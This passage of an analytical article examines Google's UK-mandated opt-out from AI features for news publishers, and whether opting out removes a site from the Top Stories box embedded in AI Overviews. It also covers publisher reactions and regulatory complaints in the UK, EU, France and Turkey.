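The CMA imposed the requirement on 3 June, and the same day Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of the setting with some UK site owners. Google began acting on their choices on 17 June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls*. By 9 July the setting had reached some sites outside the UK, including Search Engine Roundtable's own, as it reported in *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling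 Out Beyond UK Sites*. Google completed the worldwide release on 31 August, according to a note quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

Most of the legal duty took effect later, on 3 December, six months after the CMA published the binding text in its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages.

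Publishers can already exclude part of a site. Search Console lets an owner register a folder, such as everything under example.com/health/, as a separate "property" with its own setting. By default, a property inherits the setting of the nearest level above it that has one. A newspaper could therefore exclude only its health section, provided its web addresses are organized by section. A newspaper that files every article under its date can exclude a day's articles, but not its health coverage.

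According to Google's help page, an exclusion takes one to two days to take effect, and longer for some content. That is too slow for a story that people search for mainly in its first few hours. If the page-level control is equally slow, an editor won't be able to publish a scoop, watch how Google treats it and then withdraw it from AI features in time. An instruction placed in the page before publication could avoid the delay. Two respondents to the CMA's consultation proposed this kind of mechanism, similar to tags Google already supports.

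Google told the CMA that page-level controls would take nine months to build and that requiring them to be automatable or fast-acting would be disproportionate. The CMA allowed the nine months and required controls that let publishers withhold pages "effectively and efficiently", but it didn't specify how quickly they must take effect.

### Why the loss of the box is still an inference

Shehata argues that an excluded site can't appear in a Top Stories box embedded in an AI Overview, because Google promises that the site's links will not appear in AI Overviews and the box is a set of links inside one. He considers this almost certain, but calls it an interpretation because Google wrote its promise for AI Overviews as a whole and never mentioned the Top Stories box.

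The argument would fail if Google treated the box as a separate part of Search displayed inside the AI Overview. Google already makes some exceptions. The exclusion setting doesn't override a site's choice to take part in services such as Google Ads or Merchant Center, which lets shops list their products. An excluded shop's products might therefore still appear alongside an AI answer.

A similar exception for news is unlikely. Publishers don't sign up for Top Stories, so Google has no earlier choice of theirs to respect. Google has also described the box as part of the AI response, and it said in June that sites that opt out will receive no traffic or impressions from its AI features. If a newspaper that opted out stayed in the embedded box, clicks on its headlines would contradict that statement unless Google didn't count the box as part of the AI Overview.

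Google has not settled the question since Shehata raised it in July. In November Digiday's *Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out decision* reported that Google still hadn't said how the setting affects the box. On 1 December Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, again noted that Google had not confirmed that sites lose their place in it by opting out. NewzDash said in July that it would test the question, but it does not appear to have published a result.

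A publisher could test Shehata's claim by excluding one section of its site. Suppose a newspaper's entertainment and sports articles each appear in 40 of every 100 embedded boxes on searches about stories they have covered. The newspaper excludes entertainment, waits a week, and checks 100 new boxes for each section. If entertainment drops to zero and sports stays near 40, Shehata is right. The newspaper should also record what the entertainment pages look like afterwards, because that determines how much the newspaper loses by excluding them.

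### What happens to the rest of the page

Other outlets will most likely fill the embedded box. Google warns on its help page that content from other sites will remain available in AI features and "may appear similar to yours". Before the CMA imposed the rule, a roundtable participant also suggested that Google could simply use a competitor in place of a publisher that opted out, according to the regulator's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*.

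Google might instead move the box out of the AI Overview so that the excluded publisher could appear in it again, a possibility Search Engine Journal also raises. But that would change the page for every outlet and every searcher because of one publisher's choice. The move is more plausible for a local story that only one newspaper has covered, because Google would have few other articles to show.

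Google could also keep the embedded box and add a separate one for excluded publishers. NewzDash never found two boxes on one page in July, so this layout would be new. The excluded article can still appear among the ordinary results whatever Google does with the boxes, but an AI Overview above those results would probably take many of its clicks, as Agarwal and Sen found in their experiment for ordinary results in general.

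The outcome also depends on how many publishers opt out. Suppose 20 outlets have covered a story and the box shows eight articles, each from a different outlet. If one outlet opts out, Google still has 19 to choose from. If 15 opt out, only five remain, which may be too few for a box inside the AI Overview. Publishers that opt out together could therefore make a separate box more likely, while one that opts out alone mostly gives its place to a rival.

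The CMA's rule gives the controls to publishers everywhere, for content that Google uses in AI output shown to people in the UK. The CMA chose this coverage partly because a publisher that opts out could otherwise lose traffic to competitors that couldn't opt out. This doesn't help a publisher whose competitors can opt out but choose not to.

### Where the UK protection stops

The notice forbids Google from penalizing publishers in "general search outside of search generative AI features" for using the controls, for example by moving their pages down the rankings. That includes the separate Top Stories box. News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026) reports that the designation underlying the rule covers Top Stories results as well as AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Google News app.

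If Google left the Guardian out of a Top Stories box about a rail strike because the Guardian had opted out of AI features, and the box was separate from the AI Overview, Google would very probably break the ban on penalties for opting out. If the box was inside the AI Overview, the ban would probably not apply, because an AI Overview is an AI feature. The Guardian would lose a similar place on the page in both cases.

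The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* also say that Google should not introduce ranking signals "whose purpose is to downrank" publishers that opt out, or make adverse changes meant to display their content differently outside AI features. A publisher that opts out should not lose its text snippets, for instance. But the CMA accepts that Google may be unable to control every indirect effect on its rankings.

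Google moved the Top Stories box for all publishers, and it announced the new carousel a week before the rule existed. A publisher that complained would need evidence that Google meant to disadvantage sites that opt out, and none has emerged.

The definition of an AI feature leaves room for argument. It covers "generative AI-dependent features" such as AI Overviews, but the Top Stories box doesn't depend on generative AI. A publisher could argue that the box is still an ordinary search feature wherever Google puts it, so the ban on penalties would protect a place in it. Google could answer that the box is now part of an AI response, which is how its announcement described it.

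The other question is what publishers have a right to withhold. The notice requires controls over the use of content in AI features, which must cover training and grounding. If the Top Stories system picks the articles, showing a headline in the box may involve neither. On a narrow reading, Google could stop using the reporting of a newspaper that has opted out in its AI-written text and still show its headlines underneath. On a broader reading, displaying a headline inside an AI Overview is itself a use of the content, so Google must remove it when the publisher opts out. The notice and the interpretative notes don't mention Top Stories, and the CMA has not ruled on either question.

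A separate rule on fair ranking does apply to AI features. *The tiger awakes*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that Google must rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria there too. This could help a publisher that stays in the AI features and suspects that Google treats it unfairly in the embedded box, but it is less useful to one that has opted out.

Since 3 December, Google has had to publish clear information on the effect and scope of its controls, which the interpretative notes say should include the main exceptions and limitations. It may withhold details that would significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but not merely because they might influence a decision to opt out. The notes also say Google should invite feedback on anything unclear and act on it. Publishers should therefore be able to ask whether an excluded site can appear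 in the embedded box, since that seems to be a limitation of the controls.

The answer could also appear in Google's compliance reports, which are due every six months in the first year. The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires Google to explain in them the scope, function and technical basis of each control. The CMA expects Google to publish at least a summary.

### Is the box an incentive to stay in?

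The CMA based the publisher controls on a statutory power to prevent Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI features alongside its traditional search engine. The embedded box arguably creates such an incentive, though the CMA has not applied that phrase to the box.

On the pages NewzDash tracked, the Top Stories box inside the AI Overview replaced the separate one. Before the change, a publisher could have opted out of AI features and still competed for the Top Stories box on those searches. Now it has to let Google use its articles in AI answers to compete for the only Top Stories box on the page. If Google had kept the separate box as well, a publisher that opted out would have missed only the new one.

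There are good objections to this reading. The phrase describes a type of rule that the CMA may make, but only the narrower duties in the notice bind Google. The interpretative notes also allow Google to promote the benefits of its AI features and to negotiate agreements with publishers about the controls. Almost any improvement to AI Overviews gives publishers a reason to stay in them, and the CMA is very unlikely to have meant to forbid all such improvements.

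The reading is more useful as an argument for changing the rule than as evidence that Google has broken it. The CMA must keep the rule under review and can change it. At its roundtable, a few publishers argued that if AI features keep taking up more of the results page, opting out of them will amount to leaving search. Google was still far from that point in July, when most of the Top Stories boxes NewzDash tracked were separate from AI Overviews. But the publishers' argument gets stronger as Google moves more boxes into AI Overviews.

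### Why there is no separate control for each feature

A publisher can't opt out of AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode, or the reverse. Several respondents to the CMA's consultation asked for separate controls, arguing that the features work differently and that publishers would bargain better if they could refuse one at a time. They also warned that publishers might feel forced to stay in AI Overviews, which are hard to avoid on the results page, and so have to accept the other features too.

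Google replied that Search is one integrated product and that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as a single experience. The CMA agreed that separate controls could be effective, but decided not to require them because they might be a greater burden on Google and too many options could make it harder for publishers to choose well. It had also seen no evidence that it needed separate controls to achieve its aim, given that publishers would be able to withhold individual pages and folders.

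The CMA rejected a more drastic alternative for similar reasons. Many respondents wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that publishers could block one and allow the other. It judged that this would work about as well as better controls but cost considerably more.

A publisher that opted out through a separate switch for AI Overviews would still lose the embedded Top Stories box, because the box is inside the AI Overview. It would keep its links in AI Mode and Discover, which could be valuable. To refuse the AI-written text but keep its headline, it would need a control that separates the two within an AI Overview.

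The page-level control will presumably also withhold a page from the whole feature, so a publisher won't be able to keep an article in the box while keeping it out of the AI answer. But the control will let publishers decide article by article. A newspaper might keep its breaking news in AI Overviews, where readers can reach it through the box, and withhold a long investigation that an AI answer could summarize in a paragraph.

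### Estimating the lost clicks

A publisher can estimate what it would lose from the box with a short formula:

**Lost clicks = N × p × (e − r × s)**

N is the number of times the publisher appears in Top Stories boxes of either kind, and p is the share of those appearances that are in embedded boxes. The click-through rate is e in the embedded box and s in a separate box that replaces it. After the publisher opts out, r is the chance that a separate box returns and includes it.

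At NewzDash's July share of 15.5%, a US publisher with 100,000 appearances a month would have 15,500 in embedded boxes. These would bring 775 clicks at an assumed click-through rate of 5%. If the publisher opts out and no separate box ever returns, it loses all 775. If a separate box always returns and has a click-through rate of 3%, the publisher recovers 465 clicks and loses 310. If one returns a fifth of the time, which still seems generous for a publisher that opts out alone, it loses 682.

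The share of its traffic that a publisher loses matters more than the number of clicks. If its other 84,500 appearances also get a 3% click rate, they bring 2,535 clicks, for a total of 3,310. The publisher would then lose between 9% and 23% of its clicks from Top Stories boxes by opting out. Both the 5% and the 3% are invented, and a publisher with better figures can replace them.

The formula leaves out clicks that the excluded article gets in the ordinary results, so it probably overstates the loss from the box. Wilson-Beales likewise treats the AI clicks in Google's new click reports as traffic that a publisher puts at risk by opting out, since some of those readers may still arrive another way. But a publisher that opts out can't expect the gain that Agarwal and Sen measured when they hid AI Overviews, because it would usually still be competing with an AI Overview written from other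 outlets' articles.

Because publishers can exclude individual folders, they can run the calculation for each section. If 20,000 of the 100,000 appearances are for health news, where NewzDash found only 1.52% of US boxes embedded, excluding that section would put about 15 box clicks at risk. Excluding the same number of entertainment appearances, where 35.05% of boxes were embedded, would put about 350 at risk. A publisher worried mainly about the box could exclude health with little risk to its box clicks, although it would also lose any clicks its health articles get from links in the AI-written text.

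For some publishers the box will be a small part of the decision, because the exclusion setting also covers AI features in Discover. Shehata reports that Discover supplies 70% or more of Google traffic for many of the publishers his firm works with. Only part of that traffic comes from AI features. Wilson-Beales found that on most of the publisher sites he checked, those features supplied a large share of visibility in Discover but a much smaller share of clicks. Even so, if a publisher gets 700,000 of its million monthly Google clicks from Discover and AI features supply 5% of those, opting out would lose it 35,000 clicks a month, assuming none of those readers came back another way. That is 45 times the largest loss from the box in the example above.

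## What publishers and regulators say about the change

Most publishers who have spoken publicly about Google's AI features intend to stay in them or to test the opt-out before deciding. Several trade bodies have complained to regulators about those features, but published accounts of the complaints don't appear to mention the embedded Top Stories box.

Statements like these are good evidence of what publishers plan to do and want from Google, but poor evidence of how the box has affected traffic. None of the speakers has published traffic figures for the box, and most have something to gain. A publisher negotiating a license has a reason to stress its losses, and Google has a reason to stress the clicks it sends.

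### Google's case and two reactions from Barry Schwartz

Google argues that people following a developing topic often want to read an article, and that the carousel makes timely articles easier to see. In a February speech, Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, said publishers had worried about getting credit for their work and that Google had responded by putting more links in AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers*).

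The next day, Arun Venkataraman, who runs Google's research partnerships with the news industry, said internal data showed no fall in overall referrals from search, but that the visits were going to a wider range of sites. He and Chartbeat could both be right if small sites that Chartbeat doesn't measure gained the clicks that established news sites lost. But Google hasn't published the data, and established newspapers have lost readers whether or not he is right.

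Barry Schwartz, who reports on Google and runs his own website, supported the changes at first. In *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (Search Engine Roundtable, 7 May 2026), he welcomed an earlier set of link improvements. On 17 July, he wrote that the embedded box "can improve clicks to news publishers". After the October announcement, he commended Google for trying, but wrote in Search Engine Roundtable that it felt as if Google's efforts to drive clicks from AI search "continue to fail".

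Schwartz had no click data from Google on any of these dates, so he was making a prediction in July and giving an impression in October. The October complaint also covered years of changes to links in AI answers, not the news carousel in particular. But the carousel had been fully live on US phones for three months by then, and Schwartz, who had hoped it would work, was asking Google for evidence that it did.

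John Shehata of NewzDash was more ambivalent from the start, calling the box "a double-edged sword for publishers" in an interview with Tobitt. He worried that publishers that opted out would probably lose the box.

### Does Google want to pay in traffic?

David Buttle, the founder of Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR), thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough readers that they will let it use their articles without payment. According to Tyto's *AI Dispute Adds Heat to a Harsh Summer for the French Press* (2026), British media organizations including the Financial Times, the Guardian, the BBC and Sky formed SPUR, which had 36 members by August. The coalition wants simpler licensing and tools to track how AI systems use articles, so Buttle has an interest in showing that Google avoids paying.

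Under the CMA's rule, publishers can refuse to let Google use their content in AI features. Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google's AI visibility push complicates the opt-out* presents the argument that Google would rather not pay for each use, so it has to send publishers enough traffic from these features for them to "say yes voluntarily".

Buttle's main example was Discover, not the Top Stories box. He said Google was showing AI summaries aggressively there and had tied the opt-out for Discover to the one for its other AI features. Google could then adjust Discover so that more of a publisher's clicks came through AI features, and the publisher would lose more clicks by opting out.

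The embedded box could have the same effect even if it brings publishers no new readers. If a newspaper already gets 200 clicks a day from these boxes and Google moves them into AI Overviews, the newspaper could lose those clicks by opting out.

The timing fits Buttle's argument but doesn't prove it. Google announced the carousel a week before the CMA imposed its rule, and announced the worldwide expansion about six weeks after offering the opt-out everywhere. But Google promised more links in AI Mode in December 2025, before the CMA proposed the rule. Publishers had also been asking for better links, so Google had a reason to add them whether or not it expected an opt-out.

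### What the paid pilot covers

Google pays some publishers through a licensing pilot. Bloomberg's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025) reported that Google planned to start the pilot with about 20 national outlets. When Google announced it that December, the partners included the Guardian, the Washington Post, Der Spiegel and the Times of India. The Financial Times joined in February. By 15 October the pilot included over 400 publications, according to a post by Nick Fox that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced.

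The payments don't seem to cover the ordinary use of articles in AI Overviews. In December Google said its commercial partnerships paid for "extended display rights" and for content delivery methods such as direct data connections. The pilot's first experiments were audio briefings and AI-written overviews of articles on partners' Google News pages. Fox's October post described payment for "enhanced content to develop new AI features". None of these descriptions mentions a fee for using an article in an AI Overview or for showing its headline in the embedded box.

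Google has also rejected a payment system open to every publisher. When a podcast host asked whether Google would pursue a standardized licensing model, Fox replied, "The short answer is no," according to Briefly's *Google's search chief rejects this strategy for licensing news content*. Tobitt reports that Connal had told publishers to expect "more focused deals" as well as a somewhat broader approach. Google therefore still chooses which publishers to pay, and the rest get only traffic.

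The figure of 400 refers to publications, and one company can own dozens of them, so it doesn't show how widely Google spreads the money. Because Google hasn't disclosed the amounts, nobody outside the deals can compare them with what publishers lose when people read an AI answer and don't click through.

Buttle is probably right about most publishers, but his argument applies less well to outlets that Google wants as partners, such as the Guardian and the Financial Times, which helped form his coalition. Their deals with Google are consistent with the coalition's campaign, because a publisher can accept money for a pilot and still want payment for every other use of its work.

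### Leave, stay or test

At a Press Gazette conference in July, speakers from the Daily Mail, The Economist and the AI search company ProRata encouraged publishers to experiment with opting out, Tobitt reported. Eugene Huang, a senior strategy adviser at ProRata, said it would be "a travesty" if none of the publishers present tried it. ProRata competes with Google in AI search, so it could benefit if publishers withheld their articles from Google. Josh Muncke, who heads generative AI at The Economist, described the opt-out controls as another way to "test and experiment and learn".

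Neither the Mail nor The Economist had announced a decision by October. Muncke told a Digiday event that he didn't believe The Economist had tested the controls yet. Its choice would depend on how much traffic Google sent it and how often AI answers named it, even when nobody clicked. He expected a series of tests instead of a single decision to leave or stay.

Carly Steven of the Mail was worried about the timing. She said publishers were about to get control over individual articles when Google announced another feature that left them asking, "do we really not want to be there?" The quotation doesn't name the feature, though Digiday had just described Google's new links and article carousels. If she meant those, the Mail was already hesitating because of them before it had any data on their clicks.

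Other publishers said they were waiting for that data. Chris Dicker of Candr Media told Digiday in November that "everyone is holding off", and that publishers would decide whether to turn the features off based on clicks. The data arrived on 1 December. Four unnamed sources in Digiday's *The anatomy of publishers' Google AI click-data dilemma*, published that week, said that even low click-through rates wouldn't persuade them to opt out.

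These may not be the people Dicker was referring to, so nobody may have changed their mind. But the contrast is a reason not to treat publishers' stated conditions as firm plans. Dicker himself now thought the data was too incomplete to support a decision as big as opting out.

The sources who would stay in told Digiday that they feared giving up visibility and authority to competitors, and some valued having readers see their name even without a click. A search executive at a news publisher said few publishers had "the luxury" of staying away while search traffic was so low.

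Some publishers can also make money from appearing in AI Overviews when it brings them no visitors. They sell advertisers help with getting into AI answers, known as generative engine optimization (GEO), and can use their own visibility as a selling point. A lifestyle publisher that does this might sensibly stay in AI Overviews even if almost nobody clicks through, while a local newspaper that depends on advertising on its own pages would have much less reason to stay.

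Four people can't represent the industry, but their answers affect how to interpret any future count of opt-outs. If most publishers stay in AI features, that would be weak evidence that the features work for them, because publishers like these would stay whether or not the embedded box brought them readers. Google could still present it as a sign that the features work.

The Professional Publishers Association (PPA), a British trade body, is asking the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to press Google for a separate control for each AI feature. Eilidh Wilson, the PPA's head of policy and public affairs, told Digiday that the all-or-nothing choice is what "most concerns publishers". For example, an AI Overview might replace a click to a magazine article, while the same article could still be valuable in a longer AI conversation.

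The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has decided not to require separate controls, but the Professional Publishers Association (PPA) has arranged another briefing with it. Even with separate controls, a magazine that opted out of AI Overviews would lose its place in the Top Stories box inside them.

### The European Commission's questionnaire

The European Commission's inquiry into Google began before the embedded box existed. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Europe to investigate Google over use of publisher content for AI* that the Commission was concerned that Google might have used publishers' content without appropriate compensation and without letting them refuse. If the Commission finds a breach of competition law, it can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

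The European Publishers Council also filed an antitrust complaint against Google in February 2026. Its main argument was that most publishers cannot withstand the loss of search visibility that comes with opting out of AI, according to Greatreporter's *European Publishers Council files formal antitrust complaint against Google over AI Overviews* (2026). The Council also said Google had largely avoided the licensing deals that other AI companies had made. According to Foo's *Google est visé par une plainte des éditeurs européens auprès de l'UE*, Google called the claims inaccurate and said they were an attempt to hold back AI features that Europeans want.

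The Council's argument has since become weaker, because sites that use the AI exclusion setting stay in the ordinary results. But part of the argument applies again now that Top Stories boxes appear inside AI Overviews.

In July the Commission asked publishers for their views on the opt-out, with replies due by 28 August. Foo reported in *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Googles AI search opt-out* that the Commission wanted to know whether publishers would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. It also asked about changes to Google's "search box", the field where people type their questions, not the Top Stories box. Foo's report doesn't mention news carousels.

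A publisher could have cited the embedded box as an influence on its decision. But few publishers in the European Union could have described the box's effects from experience, because Google didn't announce the worldwide expansion until October.

The replies could help decide the outcome of the case, so publishers also had a reason to answer strategically. A newspaper might be willing to use the opt-out and still call it inadequate, because accepting it as adequate could weaken the case for making Google pay. The Commission can learn from such a reply which problems matter to the newspaper and what it wants changed, but it would need the traffic records to learn how many readers the newspaper lost.

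### Complaints from France

The dispute in France is mainly about whether Google should have agreed terms with publishers before it launched AI Overviews there on 22 July. On 11 August Apig, an alliance of about 300 daily newspapers, asked the country's competition authority to step in. Apig relies on a 2019 law that requires permission and payment for using press content, and on Google's 2022 promises to negotiate in good faith, be transparent and avoid discrimination. *French newspaper alliance urges action against Google AI Overviews* (Cakirtekin, 2026) reports Apig's objection that publishers were offered only an update to their existing license. The alternative was to withdraw by technical means, which would make them less visible.

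Landauro reports in *French press body asks competition watchdog to take action over Google AI* that Apig wants a decision like the one that sent Meta back to payment talks with French publishers. According to Tyto, Google says it notified publishers, proposed a new payment model and is still negotiating. Apig's referral to the watchdog is therefore partly a bargaining move. Apig's president, Marc Feuillée, also runs the Figaro newspaper group, which has a direct interest in how much Google pays. Blick's *Les quotidiens français unis contre les résumés IA de Google* quotes him as asking Google to share the value of journalism rather than stop innovating.

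Google seems more willing to pay for news where a regulator can force it to, which gives Buttle's argument some support. It reached agreements with 450 French publishers in 2022, after the law gave them a right to payment and the competition authority fined Google €500 million.

Apig's statement cited an estimate by the French media regulator Arcom that AI-written summaries reduced publishers' traffic by 33% to 38% in other European countries. The estimate doesn't measure the effect of the embedded Top Stories box. Apig filed its complaint 20 days after the French launch, so it had little time to measure the effect on its own members.

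Reports of the French complaint don't mention news boxes, but the French rules could treat a box differently from the AI-written text above it. PPC Land's *Google faces French complaint as AI summaries cut traffic up to 38* explains that lawmakers and the competition authority designed those rules around headlines, short extracts and small pictures shown next to a link. A news box contains headlines and pictures of this kind. Existing licenses might therefore cover the box, even if Google needs new permission to use the articles to write the text above it.

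The competition authority does not appear to have ruled on Apig's complaint. On 29 October, five other French trade bodies, representing magazines, specialist titles, online publishers and digital marketing businesses, filed their own complaint with the European Commission. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the groups have not published the complaint and that their public statement contains no traffic figures.

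The groups that filed the complaint may have given the Commission some data. Journal du Net's *Les éditeurs en ligne portent plainte contre Google* reported that they had compared traffic, click-through rates and subscriptions before and after 22 July. Sources close to the case said traffic had generally fallen, by amounts that varied widely between sites. These records could be more useful than the groups' public statements if the comparison allows for the summer holidays. They would still show little about the embedded box's effect, because Google announced the box's worldwide expansion only two weeks before the groups filed.

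One of the groups' older complaints is more relevant to the embedded Top Stories box. In July, three of the five groups said Google had not satisfactorily answered their questions about the opt-out and its effects on sites' visibility and audience, according to GESTE's *Google AI Overviews AI Mode* (2026). Whether an excluded site can appear in the box is also a question about how the opt-out affects visibility.

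### An interim order in Turkey

In November, Turkey's competition board opened an investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode and ordered Google to change its terms for news publishers while it investigates. TRT Haber's *Rekabet Kurulu'ndan Google'ın yapay zeka hizmetlerine soruşturma* reported that the board had found signs of discriminatory and exploitative conduct strong enough to justify the order. Under the order, Google's terms must not discriminate between news publishers and must reflect the economic value of their content.

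Publishers must also be able to decide how the AI features use their content without affecting their visibility in Google's other services. This wording clearly protects a publisher's visibility in a separate Top Stories box. An embedded box is harder to classify because it is inside one of the AI features the publisher would be refusing, and the report of the order doesn't mention embedded boxes.
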